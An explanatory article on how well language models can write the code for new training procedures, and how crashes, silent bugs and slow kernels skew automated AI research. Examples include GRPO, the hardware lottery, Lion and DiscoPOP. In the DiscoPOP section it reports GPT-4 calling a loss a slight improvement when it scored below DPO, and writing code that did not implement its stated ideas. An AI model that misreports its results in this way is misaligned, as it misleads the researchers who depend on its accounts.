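# Can language models write the code for new training procedures, and how does that limit AI-driven research?

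## What code a new training procedure needs

Automated AI research uses language models to do the work of machine learning researchers. The models propose an improvement to an AI system, write the code for it, run the experiment and use the result to choose the next idea. Much of this work concerns the training procedure, the full recipe by which a model learns. It includes the order of the data, the loss function (the number that training is meant to reduce), the rule for updating the model, the schedule of settings such as step size, and the loop that runs them all. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* that the ideas these models find could improve the models themselves.

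An idea for a new training procedure starts as a sentence or a formula, and someone has to turn it into code before anyone can test it. If a language model cannot write the code, even a good idea goes untested, and if it writes the code incorrectly, the experiment won't test the idea. How often either happens depends on how hard the code is to write, which ranges from adding one number to a settings file to weeks of specialist work.

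### One training step

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeats a cycle of steps. The forward pass computes the network's output for a batch of examples, and the loss function turns the errors in that output into a single number, the loss. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Finally, the update rule, or optimizer, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

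Suppose a network has one weight, w = 3, and predicts y as w times x. For the example x = 2, y = 10, it predicts 6. The squared-error loss is 16, and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. A step size of 0.01 moves w to 3.16, and the loss on the same example falls to about 13.5.

Large models have billions of weights, and nobody works out their gradients by hand. PyTorch, the standard library for building and training neural networks from ready-made operations, computes them automatically. PyTorch's *Automatic Differentiation with torch.autograd* (2021) explains that the library records every operation of the forward pass in a graph, together with that operation's rule for derivatives. PyTorch then works backward through the graph from the loss to the weights and combines the derivatives by the chain rule. Anyone who builds a forward pass and a loss from PyTorch's operations therefore doesn't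 have to write code for the backward pass.

The core of a training loop is short. In PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters* it comes to five lines:

```
pred = model(X)
loss = loss_fn(pred, y)
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The last line clears the gradients, because PyTorch otherwise adds each new gradient to the old ones.

### Four levels of change

The easiest change is to a setting in a configuration file, such as the step size, the batch size or the length of the warm-up. This takes almost no programming, but it does require some sense of which values are worth testing in a training run.

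Writing a new loss function or training loop from existing PyTorch operations is harder. The programmer has to turn a formula into operations on large arrays, keep track of the arrays' dimensions, and decide which quantities the gradient should flow through and which to treat as constants. This is roughly the level of an advanced university course. In NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026), students themselves write a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, along with a prompting baseline and a round of supervised training.

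Some training procedures need a new operation that PyTorch lacks or can only perform slowly. For this, the programmer writes a kernel, which NVIDIA's *Kernels and Device Functions* defines as a function that runs on the graphics processor (GPU) and that the main program launches across thousands of threads. Each thread handles a small piece of the data. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, there are often millions of threads, grouped into blocks. Programmers usually write kernels in CUDA or Triton. CUDA gives them close control over individual threads and memory. Triton's documentation describes it as a Python-based language and compiler for custom neural network kernels, in which the programmer works on blocks of data and the compiler handles the individual threads.

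Even a trivial kernel has its traps. A CUDA kernel that adds two lists of numbers serves as the worked example for Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench*, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. With the names shortened, its heart comes to two lines:

```
int i = threadIdx.x + blockDim.x * blockIdx.x;
if (i < n) sum[i] = x[i] + y[i];
```

The first line gives each thread its own position in the list. The second line checks that the position is within the list, which is necessary because threads come in whole blocks. For a list of 1,000 numbers and blocks of 256, the program launches 1,024 threads, and without the check the 24 extra threads would write past the end of the list. A fast kernel for a real layer also has to divide the work well, move data between several kinds of memory and suit a particular chip.

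PyTorch cannot automatically differentiate a hand-written kernel, so to use one in training, the programmer must also derive the gradient and write the backward pass. According to PyTorch's guide to custom functions, a function made of built-in operations normally needs no backward code, while any other function needs a forward method, a backward method and a numerical check that the two agree.

The last level is a change to how the work is split across many GPUs. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the training code divides the data, the layers or the individual weight matrices among many chips, which exchange results at every step. An idea that is simple to implement on one GPU may not work with this division. For example, an update rule that needs a whole weight matrix cannot run as written when eight chips each hold an eighth of it. The programmer needs to know what every chip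 holds at every moment, how long it takes to move that data, and how to find faults that appear only when many machines run together. Si and colleagues say that implementing some ideas correctly, including system-level optimizations, would require a better coding system than theirs.

The level of an idea also depends on the code one starts from. *Loss Types*, a documentation page for the training library Swift, lists several published loss functions that users can select with one setting, `loss_type`. Someone had to program each of them when it was new. The reinforcement learning library verl keeps its losses in a registry to which users can add their own. As libraries add published methods, more ideas become easy to implement, and a system that starts from a codebase with many methods built in can look like a better programmer than it is.

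### A new loss: GRPO with and without clipping

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer should do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) built on PPO to introduce Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematical problems. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with their average.

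With the symbol ρ for the ratio of new to old probability, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), training maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{i,t}\big)-\beta D_{KL}\Big\}$$

where

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

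θ stands for the model's weights, and 𝔼 is the average over questions q and the answers sampled for them. G is the number of answers in a group, and J_i is what the i-th answer, o_i, contributes. |o_i| is the length of that answer in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. o_{i,t} is the answer's t-th token, and o_{i,<t} is everything before it. π_θ is the probability that the current model gives to a token, and π_θold is the probability from the version that wrote the answers, so ρ is above 1 where training has since made a token more likely. The reward of answer i is r_i, and the advantage A is that reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and has a reward of 1 while the others have 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the rest about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same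 advantage.

The function clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a token belongs to a good answer and has already become 1.5 times as likely. The min is then the clipped value, 1.2 times A, which doesn't depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero. Clipping keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually an earlier version of the same model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates D_KL at each token as π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves the penalty out.

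Without the penalty, the core of the loss takes four lines of PyTorch:

```
ratio = torch.exp(logp - old_logp)
surr1 = ratio * adv
surr2 = torch.clamp(ratio, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * adv
loss  = -torch.min(surr1, surr2)
```

The code works with logarithms of probabilities, so it computes the ratio as the exponential of a difference. The minus sign turns GRPO's objective, which should be maximized, into a loss that PyTorch's optimizers can minimize. Removing clipping requires deleting the third line and changing the fourth to `loss = -surr1`. The averaging over tokens and answers stays the same, and PyTorch computes the new backward pass.

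Removing clipping is a trivial edit, but it is harder to know whether the edit tests anything. In its training run, *DeepSeekMath* updated the model only once for each batch of answers. At that update the current model and the old model are the same, so every probability ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. A human or AI researcher who removed clipping from such a loop would see no difference and might conclude that clipping is useless. The experiment needs a loop that makes several updates per batch.

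In a related case, Si and colleagues had language models look for improvements to a GRPO baseline that trained a small model on mathematics. The best result came from Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet, which dropped both the clip and the ratio, so that the loss became `-adv * logp`. Together with careful tuning of the settings, this raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The codebase already contained this loss, and the model selected it by changing `loss_type` from `grpo_clip` to `reinforce_with_baseline`. Because this was a configuration change, the result is evidence about the model's choice of experiments much more than about its ability to write training code.

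### A new layer: correct, and too slow to judge

Stanford Scaling Intelligence illustrates the next level with an imagined researcher who has a new attention mechanism that could make language models 30% more efficient. (Attention is how a model weighs the other tokens in a text as it processes each one.) The researcher easily writes a prototype in PyTorch, finds that it runs five times slower than normal attention, and then spends weeks working on GPU kernels and debugging edge cases and numerical instabilities.

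Attention and recurrent layers written in plain PyTorch are slow because PyTorch normally runs each operation as a separate kernel, which reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its output back. Plain attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, for every one of the layer's many parallel "heads". Each further operation on the scores moves all of that data again. A fused kernel avoids this by doing the whole calculation in small tiles, without storing the full table of scores. In a recurrent layer, which carries a running state from token to token, a plain PyTorch loop launches a string of tiny kernels for each token in turn, leaving most of the GPU idle.

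This makes the comparison unfair. Suppose attention normally takes a fifth of each training step. A version five times slower makes the whole step 1.8 times as long, so in a run of fixed duration the model trains on only 56% as much data. The new layer may well perform worse for that reason alone. Comparing the two after equal numbers of steps would show whether the new layer learns better, but not whether it would be worth the compute it used once somebody had optimized it.

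Companies may abandon a method because it lacks a kernel. PyTorch's *FlexAttention* gives the example of MosaicML, which trained language models with ALiBi, a variant of attention that lowers the score of distant tokens. The company later switched to another method and gave "lack of kernel support" as the main reason. FlexAttention addresses this problem by letting researchers write a few lines of Python that modify the attention scores, from which the compiler produces a fused kernel and its backward pass. For variants that fit this template, a new operation becomes about as easy to program as a new loss.

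FlexAttention only partly solves this problem. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that it reaches roughly 60% of the throughput of FlashAttention-3, a hand-optimized kernel, on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and falls much further behind the best kernels on the newer Blackwell chips. Researchers who found a variant that worked tended to run into this speed limit, and experts then had to port the code to a lower-level language. A new backend runs 1.2 to 3.2 times faster than the old one on workloads limited by arithmetic, but it cannot yet compute gradients for a learnable bias added to the attention scores, which a researcher might naturally try. The template does not help with layers that don't use attention at all.

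### Three ways for the code to fail

Code that does not run is the most visible failure. The program stops with an error message, for example that the dimensions of two arrays don't match, and a capable programmer can often use the message to fix the code. In the experiments of Si and colleagues, most such errors occurred when changes were complicated or used outside packages that the environment did not support. One idea that failed this way was to add a learned value function to GRPO, in effect restoring the part of PPO that GRPO had removed.

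A silent error is worse, because the code runs and looks right but does not compute what its author intended. If the training loop omits `optimizer.zero_grad()`, every step uses the sum of all gradients so far, yet the model may still improve for a while. In the GRPO code, a programmer might compute `old_logp` from the current model and forget to mark it as a constant. The ratio is then always 1, the gradients through the current log-probability and `old_logp` cancel, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The printed loss is zero, but this does not reveal the mistake. The loss is also zero in a correct run with one update per batch, since the advantages within a group sum to zero.

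Some silent errors make the results look better. A language model must predict each token using only the earlier ones. Several times during early development, Si and colleagues found that generated changes to attention leaked information from future tokens, which lowers the loss because the model can copy tokens instead of predicting them. They added a final evaluation in which the model generates one token at a time, so there is no future text to leak.

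Code can also be correct but too slow, like the attention prototype. KernelBench checks for all three failures in order: whether a kernel compiles, whether its output matches that of a PyTorch reference on five sets of random inputs, and how fast it runs. It can check the output because the slow PyTorch version already exists. A new loss function usually has no such reference. PyTorch's numerical gradient check can confirm that a backward pass matches its forward pass, but it can't detect that the forward pass computes the wrong formula. The formula can only be checked against the author's description of the idea, which is often just a sentence or two.

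### The research loop

An automated research system combines these pieces in a cycle. A language model, the ideator, proposes a batch of ideas in words. The implementer, which is either another model or the same model in a second role, writes the code. The system runs the experiments, measures the results and passes them back to the ideator, which proposes the next batch. In other designs, a single agent does everything. An agent is a language model that works in a loop of writing code, running it and reading the results.

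In the system that Si and colleagues built, the implementer writes ten candidate edits to a baseline program in parallel for each idea. If an edit cannot be applied to the existing files, the implementer gets the error log and up to two chances to revise it. The system takes the first edit that can be applied and runs the edited program on a GPU for a fixed training time. Evolutionary search then uses the scores to generate the next batch, which combines variations on ideas that beat the baseline with ideas unlike the earlier ones.

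This procedure never checks that the code implements the idea. It accepts any edit that can be applied to the files. If the program later crashes, the run ends with no further attempt at repair, and the idea counts against the completion rate, which is the share of proposed ideas whose code runs and returns a valid result. Code with a silent error can still get an ordinary score, which the search attributes to the idea as described. A slow implementation completes less training in the time allowed and gets a poor score. The search learns from pairs of ideas and scores, and the score alone doesn't distinguish a bad idea from a good idea with bad code.

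## How the ability to write code can narrow a search

Human researchers also can't always tell whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or bad code, and they have limited time to find out. Some argue that this has pushed the field toward ideas that existing software already handles well.

### Ready-made kernels and unusual models

Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, made this argument about kernels. Engineers put most of their effort into a few large kernels for popular operations, and they measure their progress on models already five years old. Programming libraries come to consist mainly of calls to those kernels. Unfamiliar models gradually become harder to try, while familiar ones keep getting faster.

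Barham and Isard ran into the problem while working on capsule networks, a design for recognizing images. A capsule outputs a vector rather than the single number that an ordinary artificial neuron outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that some part of an object is present, and its direction describes properties such as the part's position and size. A convolution, a standard layer in image networks, slides a small filter across the picture and multiplies and adds single numbers. The capsule version multiplies many small matrices instead, and there was no ready-made kernel for that operation.

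Barham and Isard could make the capsule operation run reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but not on GPUs or TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. They tried compilers that generate a kernel from a formula, but even for a standard convolution, an hour of automatic searching produced a kernel that fell short by a factor of eight. The best solution was to rearrange the capsule operation to fit existing kernels, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary. They described a "performance cliff" for operations outside the set that engineers had already identified as important.

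Programmers could reduce this slowdown. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, had already used one of these kernel-generating compilers to make capsule training 2.2 times faster. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) presented two more ways to speed up the operation.

A more serious objection is that capsule networks may have failed because the idea itself was flawed. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 versions. The capsules were supposed to assemble the parts of each picture into a hierarchy, but the connections between them hardly changed from one picture to the next. Many capsules also received almost no gradient and stopped learning. A faster kernel would fix neither problem. Still, a slow implementation also makes it harder to find out that an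 idea is bad, and this diagnosis came more than five years after the network it examined.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) generalized the argument in the essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her examples include neural networks, whose potential became clear only once GPUs were available, and the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited an earlier style of AI based on symbols and logic. In her account, poor tools can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

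Hooker concedes that it is hard to model how AI would have developed on different chips, since nobody can rerun its history. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, measured how well code works outside the usual combination of software and hardware. The team sampled functions from three popular libraries and ran the tests for each function on a GPU and a TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests. Of the functions the team could time on both chips, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. These figures come from software that is now several years old. They show that unusual combinations can make code fail or run much more slowly, but not that the field has lost a valuable idea as a result.

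Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, who work at Google DeepMind, set out the main objection to the hardware lottery argument on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. The objection is that deep learning won fairly, because it kept improving as researchers gave it more computing power, and that ideas compete on more equal terms when everyone uses the same kind of chip. They reply that this uniformity may only hide the lottery, because an idea that doesn't reduce to multiplying large matrices never gets a fair trial. Their reply is limited but seems right. The success of deep learning is good evidence that it works, but we can infer very little from it about methods that nobody could run at the same scale.

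Better tools can reduce the disadvantage. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind PyTorch's FlexAttention, describes a "software lottery" that favors attention variants with an existing fast kernel. FlexAttention's template helps many of the others, and the compiler in *Flashlight* (2025) extends support to variants whose calculation depends more freely on the data. But Flashlight's evaluation covered only running finished models, and a researcher with a new training procedure also needs the backward pass.

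An automated research system inherits all these kernels and compilers, and is also limited by the code its implementer can write. A language model that could write any kernel on request would make research much less confined to the methods that existing tools support, but one that writes only familiar code well would confine it further.

### A simple model

Suppose the implementer builds an idea correctly with probability p, and the idea scores v if it is built correctly and zero otherwise. Its average score is then p × v. Scoring failures as zero is realistic, since Si and colleagues gave failed ideas a reward of zero when they trained an ideator by reinforcement learning.

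Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a simple idea has v = 0.50 and p = 0.95, so it scores 0.475 on average. A complex idea is better, with v = 0.60, but the implementer builds it correctly only 40% of the time, so it averages 0.24. An ideator that learns from these scores will learn to propose the simple idea. The complex idea would have the higher average only if the implementer built it correctly more than 79% of the time.

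Much of this gap comes from scoring failure as zero. A crashed experiment wastes time, but the researcher still has the baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 0.45 (another invented number) and a failed idea gets that score instead of zero. The simple idea then averages 0.498 and the complex one 0.51, so the order reverses. However, this rule doesn't penalize an ideator for proposing ideas that nobody could build.

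The other remedy is to try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Multiplying this by v gives the average score when the implementer may make up to k attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Simple idea | Complex idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.522 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.596 |

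The complex idea overtakes the simple one when the implementer is allowed up to four attempts. The implementer uses only about 2.2 attempts on average, because it can stop at its first success. A failed attempt wastes little time if the code crashes in the first seconds, but much more if it crashes after hours of training.

When only the best result of a search matters, complex ideas can be worth including even without retries. Suppose the search can test two ideas, once each. Replacing one of two simple ideas with a complex one lowers the average result from 0.475 to 0.358, but the better of the two results rises, on average, from 0.499 to 0.525.

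### When retrying fails

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. But a 40% success rate could mean either that the implementer succeeds on 40% of its attempts at every complex idea, or that it always succeeds on 40% of complex ideas and never on the other 60%. In the second case, retrying doesn't help, and the average stays at 0.24 after any number of attempts.

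Real tasks lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the formula can hold for each problem while the average over many problems improves far more slowly. Early attempts solve the easy problems, and later attempts go to problems with a tiny chance of success.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence reports that an older model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software problems, with one attempt per task and 56% with 250. If every task had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts per task would have been enough to solve about 58%.

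Repeated attempts to implement a new training procedure are likely to fail for the same reason. Each time, the implementer may misread the formula in the same way, lack a required software package, or know too little about a new chip. An error message can help because it makes the next attempt different from the last. A system also has to retry the step that fails. Si and colleagues' system gives each idea ten tries at producing an edit that can be applied to the existing files, but only one try at producing a program that works.

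### Errors that look like results

Retries depend on a signal that something went wrong, and a silent error gives none. The model can include silent errors as another possible outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the implementer builds the complex idea correctly 40% of the time, writes code that crashes 35% of the time, and makes a silent error the remaining 25% of the time. A silent error leaves the score at 0.45.

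With one attempt, the search wrongly records the idea as poor 25% of the time. If the system retries after every crash until something runs, it ends up with correct code in 0.40/0.65, or 62%, of cases and a silent error in the other 38%. Allowing more attempts cannot raise the 62%, because the system stops as soon as the code runs. Retrying makes false verdicts more common because silent errors replace some of the crashes. The search then moves away from the idea, whereas a crash would at least have left it recorded as untested.

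General-purpose checks catch only some of these errors. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs "lack universal correctness criteria", because the right output depends on what the operation is for. *torchtest2* (2026) introduces a tool that tests a PyTorch model before training begins. Such a tool could not catch 15 of the 18 silent training errors in a public collection. Those 15 were in parts that a new training procedure often has to change, such as the training loop, the data loading, the communication between GPUs or the library itself.

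Repeating the experiment guards against an error only if the repetition doesn't share it. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from human research. The standard way to train a model for mathematical reasoning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Several papers reported that methods mixing the two kinds of training did better.

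Limozin and colleagues traced much of the apparent gain to two bugs in widely used training software. The larger one was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. When the software processed a batch in several parts and kept the optimizer on the CPU, only the gradients from the first part reached the optimizer. If a batch were split into eight equal parts, the model would learn from only one eighth of the data. The other bug gave some tokens too much weight in the average loss. Together, the two bugs lowered the SFT model's average score from 54.0 to 48.3.

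The mixed methods ran on other software that didn't have the DeepSpeed bug, so the comparison was unfair to the standard method, SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With both bugs fixed, the standard method averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. The papers came from separate teams, but their agreement was weak evidence because their baselines relied on the same faulty software or copied its results. A comparison with verl, a separately written library, exposed the problem when the same SFT scored 53.8 there.

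One of the mixed methods had a weak baseline because of poorly chosen settings, such as the step size, rather than bugs. When Limozin and colleagues repeated its supervised training with those settings, the score was again 48.3, so the settings had lowered it about as much as the bugs had. A search can therefore reject a good idea because of poor settings, even when the code is correct.

### Three ways to lose an idea

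Some ideas are never proposed. Human researchers avoid ideas they expect to be painful to build, and a model that proposes ideas can learn the same habit when it is trained on their scores. Si and colleagues found that theirs drifted toward a few simple ideas. The people who set up a search can also exclude ideas in advance by limiting which parts of the program it may change. This loss is the hardest to measure because the experiment's records don't include ideas that were never proposed.

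Other ideas are proposed but not built. These failures lower the completion rate, and researchers can read the failed ideas and judge whether they were promising. Si and colleagues found promising ideas that their implementer could not execute.

The remaining losses are ideas that the implementer builds wrongly and the search then rejects. In the records, they look the same as ideas that were built correctly and failed. To find them, someone has to read the code or rebuild the idea with different tools.

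The completion rate can be misleading because it rises when the system attempts fewer complex proposals. In the invented example, if half the proposals are simple and half complex, 67.5% of them succeed. If the ideator shifts to 90% simple proposals, the rate rises to 89.5%, although the implementer has not improved.

The losses also make each other worse. Crashes and false verdicts teach the ideator to avoid certain ideas, and it may keep avoiding them after a better implementer arrives. A system that learned to avoid the complex idea when it worked 40% of the time would not detect a rise to 90% unless something led it to try the idea again.

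### What would test the model

The weakest assumption in the model is that the complex idea is worth more, and human research gives some reason to doubt it. Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many published changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and found that most did not improve performance (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*).

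Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained a standard Transformer with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions on the same data. Only two of the changes clearly helped after the team corrected for the number of comparisons, and one of them made training collapse at 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, held up at both sizes and modifies a single line of the attention formula.

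If most ideas bring no improvement, a system that fails to build half of them loses less than it seems to. But both studies tested published ideas, which somebody had already managed to build, so they provide little evidence about ideas that never got past the coding stage. Zhao and colleagues also used the same training settings for every version, which may have hidden some gains. And even if only one idea in a search is good, the search can succeed only if the system builds that idea correctly.

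If the model is right, experiments should show that a system rewarded for its average score drifts toward simple ideas, so that its completion rate rises while its best result improves little or not at all. The best results should come disproportionately from complex ideas that seldom run. If they come instead from changed settings and small edits, as the best GRPO result of Si and colleagues did, then either complex ideas are worth less than the model assumes or the implementer is still failing to get the good ones to run.

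Giving the same list of ideas to a weaker and a stronger implementer would help separate these explanations. If coding limits the search, the ideas that only the stronger implementer can complete should be mostly complex, and some of them should beat the previous best. If the stronger implementer completes many more ideas but the same simple idea still performs best, the ideas are the limit.

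## Searches confined to a loss function or an update rule

Fewer ideas fail because of bad code when people write most of the program and let the search change only one small piece, such as a loss function or an optimizer's update rule. Researchers ran such searches before language models could program. The inputs and operations they allowed determined what each search could find.

### From menus to basic mathematics

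In neural architecture search, a program picks layers from a list that experts designed and connects them into a network. Most combinations run because every layer on the list already has working code, but the search cannot invent a new kind of layer or a new way of learning. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) noted in *AutoML-Zero* that these lists contained so many good options that advanced search methods often did only slightly better than picking at random.

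AutoML-Zero searched for whole programs built from basic mathematical operations. Each program had three functions: Setup filled a small memory, Predict produced an output for an example, and Learn changed the memory once the right answer was known. Each function was a list of instructions drawn from 65 operations at roughly high-school level. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives. The search began with empty functions, then repeatedly copied a good program and changed the copy at random. It still found two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, with the backward pass built from those basic operations.

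This freedom meant the search needed a lot of computation. Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹², so the team had to test thousands per second on each processor core, which is possible only with tiny tasks. The surrounding loop was also fixed to supply one example at a time, and every vector had to be as long as the input, so no program could choose its own data or build a layer wider than its input.

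### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that could change only the optimizer. Each candidate program took the weights, the current gradient, the step size and two variables that could carry information from one step to the next, and returned an update. It could use 45 mathematical functions but no loops or conditional statements.

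The best of two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer. Evolution starting from AdamW did better, but in early trials invalid programs overwhelmed the search. The team added a check that inferred the type and shape of every variable and rejected faulty programs before they ran. A typical search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but needed to train models with only about a tenth of them, largely because the check also identified programs that computed the same thing as others.

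The result was Lion, whose update rule is

$$c_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t)+\lambda w_{t-1}\big),\qquad m_t=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t .$$

Here g is the gradient, m is the momentum (a running average of past gradients), w is a weight, η is the step size, and the λ term pulls weights toward zero. By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. Because of the sign function, a weight moves the same distance whether its c is 0.001 or 5, apart from the pull toward zero. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which stores a second running average to scale its steps.

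The search produced a messier program. It computed a number's sign by dividing the number by the square root of its square, and it contained a hyperbolic cosine that never affected the weights. People simplified the program into the rule above.

Earlier optimizer searches could not have produced Lion, because they fixed the way momentum was tracked. Lion uses one mixture of momentum and gradient to compute the step and another to update the stored momentum. The interface that Chen and colleagues chose also limited the search. It gave a program only one gradient per step, so the program could not use a second gradient from a different point, and it did not let the program store a third variable.

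Google has used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. In the team's tests, Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to 2%, but on some large language and image-text datasets its difference from AdamW was not statistically significant. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later version that replaces the sign function, whose jumps can keep some models from converging, with a smooth function.

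### DiscoPOP

A language model can often write a working function at the first attempt, whereas most random changes to a program break it. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write loss functions for preference training. In this kind of training, a language model learns from pairs of answers where a rater preferred one to the other.

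The usual loss for such pairs comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). For a question x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\right),\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)} .$$

As in GRPO, π_θ comes from the current model and π_ref from a reference model, here a frozen copy of the starting model. ρ measures how much training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It starts at zero, where the loss is about 0.69. With β = 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.31 when ρ reaches 20. Other published methods use different functions of βρ, and the goal of the search was to find a better function.

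GPT-4 had to fill in a function with four inputs: the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under each of the two models. With the names shortened, DPO looks like this:

```
def loss(self, pol_w, pol_l, ref_w, ref_l):
    rho = (pol_w - pol_l) - (ref_w - ref_l)
    return -F.logsigmoid(self.beta * rho)
```

The prompt contained several known losses and their scores. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name and the code for a new loss. A quick test checked, among other things, that the function returned one number per pair. If the function failed, GPT-4 received the error message and proposed another. If it passed, the system used it to train a 7-billion-weight model for about half an hour on eight GPUs. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, on a scale up to 10, and the system added the score to the prompt.

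Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses and reported one run in full. In that run, GPT-4 proposed 18 losses, and 14 passed the test and trained a model. Three of the four that failed returned a single average instead of one loss per pair. Only one of the 14 scored higher than DPO.

Some of the code in the printed run also fails to implement the idea GPT-4 proposed. One proposal was to move gradually from one loss to another during training, but the function had no access to the step number, so the code used ρ as a stand-in for time. Another was to give recent examples more weight. The function had no access to when examples arrived either, so the code weighted them by their position in the batch, which is unrelated to their age. That loss scored 7.872, just below DPO's 7.888, but GPT-4's next message described it as a slight improvement and built on it. The resulting loss, which had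 no weighting by age, was the run's only success. It multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9, and by a further half when ρ is negative.

A similar fault appears in the loss with the second-highest score in the search, "Adaptive Quantile Loss". It is supposed to track a moving threshold, but the function stores nothing between calls, so the threshold restarts from 0.5 each time and always stays between 0.495 and 0.505. These functions all ran and some scored well, but their scores are not evidence about the ideas in their descriptions.

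### Did DiscoPOP beat DPO?

The loss that the team named DiscoPOP is

$$f(\beta\rho)=\big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\right)+\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho},\qquad \tau=0.05,$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The loss is close to DPO when ρ is very negative and close to an exponential when ρ is large. In between it behaves oddly. With β = 0.05 it is 0.786 at ρ = −2.4, 0.847 at zero and 0.878 at 1.4, so at the start of training it pushes the model slightly toward the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that this stretch may catch pairs with unreliable labels. In their movie-review data, 1.35% of the pairs lay in it, and the two answers in those pairs were closer in quality than usual.

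| Test | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, used in the search | 7.888 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| The same, adjusted for answer length | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Reddit summaries, wins against the human-preferred ones | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 82.8% | 81.9% |

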